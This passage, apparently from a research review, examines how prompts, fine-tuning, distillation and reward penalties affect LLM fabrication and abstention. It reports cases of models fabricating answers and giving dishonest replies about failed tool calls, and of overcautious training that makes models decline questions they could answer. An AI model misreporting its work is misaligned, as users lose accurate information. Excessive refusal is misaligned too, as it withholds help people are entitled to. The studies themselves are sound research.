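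The other limit is that fictional names remove a common cause of fabrication, the familiarity of a real name. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar, and none of the document's fictional star systems could be. Testing whether rule lists cause fabrication would require asking models obscure questions about the real world while varying only the number of unrelated rules.

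### What a label tells the reader

Suppose a reply makes 20 factual claims, 4 of them false, and the model labels some of the 20 "[Unverified]". Recall is the share of false claims that are labelled, and precision is the share of labelled claims that are false. The table compares three ways of labelling the same reply.

| Claims labelled | False claims among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
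| 10 | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| All 20 | 4 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 80% |

Labelling every claim gives perfect recall but doesn't help the reader choose which claims to check. The labels in the first row offer a modest benefit. A reader with time to check ten claims would find three false ones by following the labels, compared with two on average by picking ten at random. One of the ten unlabelled claims is also false, and a reader who takes a missing label as a sign of safety would miss it. Only the labels in the third row would save the reader much work.

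Taken literally, the usual rule pushes a model towards the second row, since nothing it recalls without a search tool counts as verified. If the model doesn't take the rule literally, it has to choose its own standard for what to label, which the user doesn't know. With a search tool, the label can mean specifically that the model looked for a source and found none.

### Whether words of doubt match a model's uncertainty

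The value of a label thus depends on whether models mark the right claims as doubtful. Most research on this has studied ordinary hedges such as "I think" and "possibly" rather than bracketed labels. In 2024 Gal Yona and colleagues proposed a way to score how well a model's words match its uncertainty, and found that commercial models did poorly when answering short factual questions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets.

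They split each reply into claims and gave each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, as judged by another language model. Confidence is how well the claim agrees with 20 further replies that the model gives to the same question. For a reply with N claims, the score is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model states a birthday as plain fact, its decisiveness is about 1. If only 6 of the 20 other replies agree with that date, its confidence is 0.3, and the claim scores 0.3. If the model had written that the date was a guess and probably wrong, its decisiveness and confidence would have been close, and the score would have been near 1.

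The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence had equal weight. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often expressed no doubt. With the best of four simple instructions for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference. More elaborate prompts, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

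One prompt used a method designed to match confidence to accuracy, telling models to set out relevant facts and reflect on them before stating their confidence. Scores worsened from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

Liu and colleagues got larger gains from "metacognitive" prompts, which tell a model to examine its own confidence and express it in its answer. A language model wrote these prompts from a template. They improved scores by up to 61%, though typical gains were smaller, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. A prompt can therefore make hedges considerably more informative.

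A perfect score would not guarantee good labels, because the measure checks whether a model's wording matches the consistency of its answers, not whether they are true. A model that repeats the same misconception in all 20 replies scores better if it states it without a hedge.

Another possibility is that models use hedges consistently but in their own way. A model might always use "perhaps" when its confidence is 80%, and a user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing it. The averages were fairly stable within one dataset but changed between datasets, so a hedge could mean one level of confidence in general trivia and another in science. Within a dataset,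 the averages for different hedges were close together.

Models tended to rank hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. On a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, but 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses. If the same is true of labels, readers may learn little more about the risk of error from "[Inference]", "[Speculation]" and "[Unverified]" than they would from a single label.

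A metacognitive prompt made the hedges harder to tell apart. The spread in average confidence across hedges fell from 29% of the mean to 13% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22% to 15% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts in *MetaFaith* made models' wording match their confidence better as human readers would judge it, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a better overall match does not give each expression a precise meaning.

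Context can also make models hedge less when hedging would be most useful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, where a tool failed to return a usable value, only one of 5,111 replies gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

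A developer can get better hedges by taking the choice of hedge away from the model, much as Moon did with the confidence threshold. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence separately, then adjusts the hedges in the finished reply to match. This consistently beat prompting across models and benchmarks. But the hedges can only be as good as the confidence estimate, and the most reliable estimate required several replies to each question, which takes a lot of computation.

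### How readers respond to doubt and confidence

Hedges influence readers. Zhou and colleagues found that people looked up most hedged answers and relied on most of those stated plainly. Liu and colleagues cite other studies in which expressions of uncertainty made users more cautious and improved the accuracy of people working with an AI system. A misplaced hedge therefore wastes readers' time by sending them to check something true.

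Readers may not question an answer that a chatbot gives without expressing doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, some could also request an answer from an AI model. They declined 3% of the questions, compared with 44% among participants without that option.

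The researchers deliberately used wrong AI answers, which they had recorded in advance from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always failed on these questions. In later experiments, where people weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. So people with access gave up some answers they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

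Financial incentives made people with AI access slightly more likely to decline questions. In one experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and were reminded of this before every question. Those with AI access declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without payment, while those without access declined 41% under the same payment. When there was no payment and the AI answer appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no AI answer.

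The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about chatbots in general, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. People who are used to chatbots being right may also have had good reason to trust the answer. The drop in "I don't know" replies is more informative, because it shows that an available answer can replace people's own doubt. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not test hedged advice or an AI that declined to answer, so their results don't show that a label would restore that doubt.

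### The rules one by one

The strongest evidence is for giving models permission to say "I don't know", particularly when the prompt supplies the words for abstaining, although Moon's experiment shows how many right answers models can lose this way. The long prompt that worked for Kirichenko and colleagues also told models to ask for clarification, so its success supports the combination but doesn't show how much each instruction contributed.

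Good evidence also supports rules tied to an event the model can observe. Sethi and colleagues required a model to write "OK" or "FAILED" after using a tool and before answering. This reduced dishonest replies about failed tools from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%.

Rules that demand certainty are much weaker. Mythos's protocol tells the chatbot to say "I cannot verify this" unless it can verify a claim "with 100% certainty". Under the scoring rule, a 100% threshold corresponds to an infinite penalty for errors, and a model that followed it would never answer from memory. Models don't follow stated thresholds that closely, so in practice the rule is a general request for caution, and its effect on how many questions the model declines is unknown.

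Some of the protocol's stock sentences could be false. A model that says "This is not in my training data" is guessing, because it cannot search that data. "I cannot access real-time information" is wrong if the chatbot has a search tool. For questions about real people, the protocol prescribes "I don't have verified information about this person", which would make the chatbot withhold answers it could give about someone as famous as Michael Jordan.

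Replacing forbidden phrases can be worse than leaving them in. The protocol changes "Studies show" to "I cannot cite specific studies, but", which removes the false appearance of a source but keeps the claim. It also changes "This cures" to "[UNVERIFIED] Some users report", which requires the model to invent these users if it has no information about any.

Other rules conflict with what the user wants. Suppose someone whose custom instructions include "do not infer" uploads a table of monthly sales and asks why they fell in March. The table doesn't show the cause, so the model can't explain the fall without breaking the rule. A rule that allowed inference but required the model to give the evidence for each explanation would avoid the conflict.

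Users can't rely on the model to resolve such conflicts consistently. Developers try to train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over tool output. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models don't follow this ranking reliably, and that they respond more to signs of authority or expertise than to formal priority.

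Little evidence supports the rule that a model must correct itself after an unlabelled claim. Vasileva found that self-correction helped slightly with rules such as word counts, where the model can find the mistake by rereading its reply, but rereading an invented birthday doesn't reveal that it is wrong.

A ban on invented citations is easier to justify because a user can check whether a reference exists. However, none of these experiments measured how well such a ban works, and Mythos describes no test to support its claim to have eliminated fake citations.

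## Fine-tuning on examples and written principles

A developer who doesn't want to depend on a prompt can train a model to admit ignorance. The simplest method is to ask the model many questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to decline those and answer the rest. Sorting the questions is hard because the model may answer the same one correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

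### Training on a model's own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to early open models, including Meta's LLaMA. The model answered each training question once. The researchers classed a question as certain if the model's answer matched the reference answer, and as uncertain if it didn't. In one version, they replaced the answers to uncertain questions with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", and then fine-tuned the model on both groups.

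The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the right answer to every question. The model is LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, and the questions are short factual ones such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" The counts are calculated from the accuracy and answer rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Out of 100 questions | Ordinary, familiar subjects | R-Tuning, familiar subjects | Ordinary, new subjects | R-Tuning, new subjects |
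|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 38 | 42 | 23 |
| Wrong | 33 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Declined | 0 | 56 | 0 | 70 |

On familiar subjects, the model was right on 87% of the questions it answered, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it lost 28 right answers while avoiding 28 wrong ones, so this is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The tradeoff was much better on subjects that were not in the training data, where the model lost 19 right answers and avoided 51 wrong ones.

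Zhang and colleagues preferred another version, which keeps the right answer to every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. The user gets both an answer and a warning, so this is close to a speculation label. They tested it on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented animal lives. The 13-billion-parameter model refused 96–98% of them, compared with 2–12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the tests contained no answerable questions, so they could not show whether the model also refused questions it could answer.

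The stock phrases can themselves be false. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a model trained on them replied that it was "impossible to know", although he is known to have died in Paris. The model avoided naming the wrong city, but it described its own ignorance as a fact about the world.

### How ten answers become a tag

*R-Tuning* judges each question by a single attempt. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, instead sampled ten answers from the model and calculated the share that were right. Suppose a model answers the question about Le Bas ten times and gives Paris three times, Lyon five times and Marseille twice. Different rules then give different tags:

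| Rule | Tag for this question |
|---|---|
| Check one answer (*R-Tuning*) | Uncertain, if that answer is Lyon or Marseille |
| Known if at least 10% are right (*Alignment for Honesty*) | Known |
| Known if at least 50% are right | Unknown |
| Tag each answer separately (*Alignment for Honesty*) | Three training examples answer "Paris" and seven decline |
| Measure disagreement (a variant of *R-Tuning*) | Uncertain, if the answers vary more than those to half of the other questions |

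The last rule doesn't need the right answer. It measures disagreement by the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. Here u is about 1.03, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed. Its weakness is that a model that said "Lyon" ten times would count as certain.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, also with 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 trivia questions. They compared it with the original model given a prompt saying it was appropriate to decline if it didn't know. In the table, "unknown" questions are those the original model failed to answer correctly, excluding any that the model later got right.

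| Method | Unknown questions declined | Known questions wrongly declined | Right, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Known if at least 10% are right | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Each answer tagged separately | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning with the 10% rule beat the prompt on all three measures. Tagging each answer separately produced the most abstention, both appropriate and excessive. This is to be expected, because a question with three right answers out of ten then contributes seven examples of declining.

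The ability also carried over to new material. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have read, the version trained on separate tags declined 86%, compared with 29% for the prompt and 34% for the 10% rule. The authors conclude that prompts alone are not enough, but they tried only one prompt.

### When new facts teach a model to fabricate

Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning, which used right answers alone, reduced accuracy from 100% to 88% on questions that the original model had written and could answer. The model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the training questions. Researchers had suspected for some time that such examples teach a model to state facts it has no basis for.

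Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown only if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and measured its accuracy on separate questions. Since the model had to answer those from what it had learned in pretraining, they treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

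The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. The damage came with longer training, and it was close to linear:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

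The effect was much larger when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably was still 96% at the best stopping point, but fell to 56% after the model had learned the whole set. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to errors about who founded a company, although this effect was less than half as large.

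The researchers then replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With half of the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without relabelling. Further training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer.

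*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings that help explain both results. When a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training. It produces a name if those responses were specific names and abstains if they were "I don't know". Learning new facts also makes the names in those facts more likely to appear in unrelated contexts.

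This is a problem for the version of *R-Tuning* that keeps every right answer, because it trains the model to write out facts it didn't know, while labeling them unsure. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and short answers, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or longer answers. Developers still took the finding seriously. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that fit what the model had learned in pretraining.

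### Why the tags go out of date

A tag is accurate only for the model it was made for, at the time it was made. Reusing a weaker model's tags teaches a stronger model to decline questions it could have answered. Tags from a stronger model train a weaker one to state facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues warn about.

Fine-tuning can make the tags wrong. In the *R-Tuning* experiment on familiar subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model got 42% of the test questions right before fine-tuning and 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. Tags set before fine-tuning would therefore mark many questions as unknown even though the model could answer them after it. This is probably part of the reason the model declined to answer far too often in that test.

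When a model has a search tool, the questions it can answer depend on what the search returns. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts *R-Tuning* to models that receive documents with the question. Its training targets depend on whether the model can answer with the help of those documents, so the model may be trained to answer a question when given one set of documents and to refuse it when given another.

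*KbSD* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that search on their own, with four categories of knowledge and a different training objective for each. Replacing the four objectives with one made the results worse. Favouring answers from memory too strongly risked fabrication, while favouring refusal made the model less helpful.

Recent methods also make tags easier to renew, which matters if every new model needs its own. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) sets the tags in one pass, without reference answers, using the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its own answer. The resulting model was competitive with one trained on correctness labels when both answered the same share of questions.

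*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) addresses consistent mistakes. The model first learns to predict how well its own answers agree with each other, using many questions without reference answers. It then trains on a small set of questions with known answers to correct its overconfidence. The second step is necessary because agreement correlates well with accuracy but usually exceeds it.

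All of these methods label whole answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach hedging within an answer. The researchers added words such as "possibly" or "likely" to a model's own answers, depending on how consistent its sampled answers were. Fine-tuning on the edited answers is meant to change how the model words an answer without changing which answer it gives. This method has the same weakness as the entropy rule.

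### Building a prompt into the model

Instead of tagging questions, a developer could try to train in the rules themselves. In context distillation, a model answers with the instructions present, and the developer trains a copy to give the same answers without them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this method at Anthropic. They minimised

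L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀(X|C) is the probability that the original model gives the text when it can see the prompt, and p_θ(X) is the probability that the trained copy gives it without the prompt. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they are identical.

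Distilling a prompt differs from fine-tuning on its text. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but won't start a new text with 64. A distilled model would, because it is trained to behave as if the list were already there. Similarly, fine-tuning on the words "never invent a source" mainly makes a model more likely to write that sentence, while distillation trains it to write as if that instruction were in its prompt.

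The prompt that Askell and colleagues distilled was about 4,600 words long. It contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, so it used examples instead of a list of rules. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of their tests, and it slightly improved the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. People who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

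In a small test where models chose between prewritten responses, they scored highest in the honesty category. The researchers found this "a bit ironic", since the same models fabricated information in conversation. Models are evidently better at recognising honest responses than at producing them.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed the method so that the model learns from its own answers. The student, which can't see the prompt, writes a response y to a question x. The teacher, which can, then gives its probabilities for each next token, and training minimises the average over the response of

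D_KL(π_student(· | x, y so far) ‖ π_teacher(· | C, x, y so far))

The order of the two terms determines which errors the objective penalises. The older objective penalises the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write. A small student may then spread its probability too widely, which Ye and colleagues link to hallucination. The reversed objective penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, and it applies this penalty to the student's own mistakes.

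They distilled two system prompts, one for medical questions and one for detecting harmful content, into each of three small models. In all six cases, the distilled model did better than the original model with the prompt. On medical questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% without the prompt, 72.2% with it and 76.7% after distillation. A distilled model should not normally outperform the prompted model it learned from, so part of the gain may come from practice on questions like those in the test.

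Bringing the prompt back can undo some of this. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints in 14 combinations of model and task, then gave the trained models the original text again. Accuracy fell in eight of the 14, and the models often missed questions they had answered correctly without the text. The standard objective never trains the model with the prompt present, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Adding a penalty for any difference in behaviour with and without the prompt reduced this harm in 12 of the 14.

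In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava and Witkowski (2024) found that repeating a prompt already built into the model strengthened its effect. Ordinary custom instructions often fade over long conversations, and built-in instructions and personas faded less in their experiments. The two studies measured different things, and both results could hold for honesty rules. Pasting "say 'I don't know'" into a chatbot that already has this rule built in might make it abstain even more and give fewer right answers.

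None of these studies distilled a list of honesty rules like the Reality Filter. The recent prompts concern medicine, harmful content, games, maths and personas. The closest case is *Latent Harness* (2026), which builds in seven short instructions, including one to quote evidence. It learns a shift in the model's internal activity and leaves the parameters unchanged. It trains on examples generated by the same model with the instruction present, keeping only those with correct answers.

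Distilling such a list may also not be enough, because the student copies whatever the teacher does with the rules in its prompt. If the rules make the teacher decline most of the questions it could have answered, as Moon's "I abstain" line did, the student will learn to decline them too. Distillation can make a rule permanent and save the space it takes up in the prompt, but the training objective contains no information about which answers are true.

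### Principles written by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, including how to handle uncertainty. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Unlike the Reality Filter, the constitution mostly explains the reasons behind its principles.

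The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible, but a model can't use it to decide whether a 60% chance of being right is enough to answer, because the ranking sets no penalty for errors.

Such documents affect a model only if developers use them in training. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised its own response against a written principle and rewrote it, and researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten responses. A model also used the principles to choose between two responses, and its choices supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic now has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

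OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from 2024, resembles context distillation. A model reads a written safety policy and reasons about how it applies to a request. OpenAI then fine-tunes a model on the reasoning and the response with the policy removed from the prompt. The policies concerned harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the method reduces made-up facts.

Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec includes an experiment on fabrication, such as a comparison of models trained with and without the passages on uncertainty. A written principle also can't replace the tags. To remove unsupported claims from a biography it wrote, a model first has to identify them, and it can't learn from a principle which dates it remembers correctly.

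Anthropic has published its system prompts since 2024. In the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it told the model to warn users that it might hallucinate when they asked about very obscure topics, which it described as information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". This description is close to the criterion behind the singleton rate. The prompts published for Claude 4 in May 2025 no longer had this instruction. Anthropic doesn't explain each change to its prompts, so the removal could reflect better training or a decision that the warnings were unhelpful.

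### Training a model to follow a threshold

A model that has learned to decline questions it can't answer applies the same habit for every user, but users differ in how much risk they accept. Moon therefore tried to train a model to decide when to abstain based on a threshold in the prompt. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, and 2,276 trivia questions. Moon again used the model's true-or-false judgements to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

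In the training examples, the model always answered when the prompt had no scoring rule or told it never to abstain. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, it answered only if the estimate was above that threshold. Moon then tested thresholds that were not in the training examples. In a later variant, the training examples used four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%). The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

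| Threshold in the prompt | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

When trained on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, the opposite of what the rule requires. At 75% it declined almost everything, including about 95% of the right answers that the estimate had placed above the threshold. The choice of training thresholds may explain much of this. At 90%, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target, so those examples taught the model to abstain nearly always.

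Training on four thresholds fixed the order. At thresholds of 40% and 60%, neither of which it had seen in training, the model also scored better than one that always abstains. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at a new threshold matched the rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. This variant had 50% more training examples and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

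Both versions were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Moon put an instruction unrelated to certainty, "Keep your reply to a few words.", before the question, the share of questions answered at a threshold of 75% rose from 1% to 93–94% in the first version, and to 93% in the second. When Moon stated the rule as a penalty for errors, the first version answered 32–42% of the questions and did not become more cautious as the penalty grew. The model had apparently learned to abstain in response to one form of prompt, and a user who asked for short answers would have turned off this behaviour without knowing it.

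Moon also checked whether the tags had to come from the model itself. For OLMo 3, tags based on another model's answers worked about as well, so OLMo 3 had probably learned which questions are hard in general. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with its own tags, and after training it scored above zero at the unseen threshold of 75%, where the original model had scored below zero. That result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it means the failure on OLMo 3 can't be taken as a general limit on fine-tuning.

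## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

Fine-tuning a model to abstain requires tags marking what it knows, and these go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the developer scores answers the model has just produced. The ordinary reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, encourages guessing just as accuracy scores do. The simplest correction is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. This applies the scoring rule with an error penalty to training, so the confidence threshold for answering is again t = L/(1 + L).

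### One training step

Most studies of this reward use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores them, and the training compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = reward of this response − average reward in the group

Training then adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

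Suppose a model writes eight responses to each of two questions. On the hard question, two responses are right, four are wrong and two abstain. On the easy question, five are right, one is wrong and two abstain. The table shows the advantage of each type of response.

| Response | Hard question, ordinary reward | Hard question, L = 1 | Easy question, L = 1 | Easy question, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
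| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.50 | +1.63 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −9.38 |

The ordinary reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer. With L = 1, the same step makes abstaining more likely on the hard question and less likely on the easy one, because abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever the model's accuracy on the answers it attempts is below t. At L = 1, t is 50%, and that accuracy is a third on the hard question and five-sixths on the easy one. At L = 10, t is 91%, so the step encourages abstaining even on the easy question.

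*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) used the version with L = 1. The ordinary reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while the three-valued reward preserved it. In groups that contained a right answer, abstention fell over training. Across four sets of factual questions, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with the ordinary reward. In the paper's headline comparison, the hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

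Training can only reinforce an "I don't know" that the model has written. If all eight responses in the example were wrong, they would all receive −L, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* contains the most detailed test of different penalties, and it also found that leading models mostly ignored penalties stated in a prompt. In it, Mohamadi, Wang and Li test a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with logic puzzles about an island where every inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to work out which of five to seven inhabitants were liars. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of six penalties on 80,000 puzzles, always with a prompt that allowed "I don't know".

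With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, errors fell below 1%, and with a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

The exact error rates are uncertain because the paper's figures don't fully agree. At L = 1, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% for other outcomes rather than the reported figure of under 2%. A chart caption gives error rates of 10–15% for penalties of 10 or more, but the model answers nothing at those penalties, so it can't make errors. All the other figures still show a large fall in the error rate.

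The model could still solve puzzles. At L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around the 80th training step, then fell back to 10% by the 300th, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. On one hard puzzle, the unpenalised model wrote that it was stuck and then gave a wrong answer. The version trained with L = 1 reached a similar point and wrote "I don't know". Across repeated attempts at this puzzle, the rate of wrong answers was 48% for the unpenalised model and 8% for the L = 1 version.

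Some abstentions that look excessive follow from the penalty. At L = 10, the model always declined two puzzles that the unpenalised model solved 86–88% of the time, which was the right choice because the reward favours answering only when the chance of being correct is above 91%. But it also declined 72% of the time on a puzzle that the unpenalised model always solved, which was excessive even with this penalty.

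### Results on MATH and medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the results per 100 problems.

| Penalty L | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right, among problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3% |
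| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8% |

Raising L from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 lost 19 right answers to avoid 2.5 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than about 7.6 right answers do good. The researchers chose the best stage of each training run using the same problems they report results on, so these figures may be slightly too favorable.

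One way to check whether the model declined the right problems is to see how the unpenalised model did on them. On the 154 problems that the L = 1 version usually declined, the unpenalised model was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall.

Medical questions depend more on memory than on reasoning, so they are closer to the questions on which chatbots fabricate answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The model had too little medical knowledge to avoid wrong answers and still be useful. At L = 5, it answered only 7% of the questions, and 87% of those answers were correct.

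This experiment also compares prompting and training more cleanly than the tests of commercial models did. Before any training with penalties, the same model abstained 6.6% of the time when its prompt included a penalty of 1, and 5.9% when the penalty was 5. Training with those penalties produced abstention rates of 46% and 93%, respectively.

### One model for several penalties

A company can't easily run a separate model for every level of risk its users might accept, so Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from the five values and stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

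They suggest that the model partly learned to ignore the number. A model that ignores it gets the same average reward as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values, and can do fairly well by learning a single level of caution. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 scored slightly better. They also note that a prompted version of a related method, described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, did not adapt to the user's threshold.

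Replacing the number with plain language produced a much larger response. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 17,000 maths problems, each followed by one of five instructions. The boldest told the model to be "very optimistic" and always attempt an answer, and the most cautious told it to be "quite careful and avoid guessing". The reward for abstaining depended on the instruction. On problems from AIME, a hard American maths competition, errors fell from 79.1% with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious one, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

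This result is encouraging for users who want to control a chatbot's caution through instructions, but the test used the same instructions as the training, so it doesn't show that the model would respond to a user's own wording. Arora and colleagues also changed the training objective, which may explain part of the difference from Reinforced Hesitation.

### Training the decision or the confidence

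A developer can train a model to state its confidence and have a program withhold answers below a threshold, instead of rewarding the model's decision to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH, using RLCR, which rewards both correctness and accurate confidence. The table shows results per 100 problems.

| Penalty L | Confidence training: right | Confidence training: wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: right | Reinforced Hesitation: wrong |
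|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 88.5 | 11.4 |
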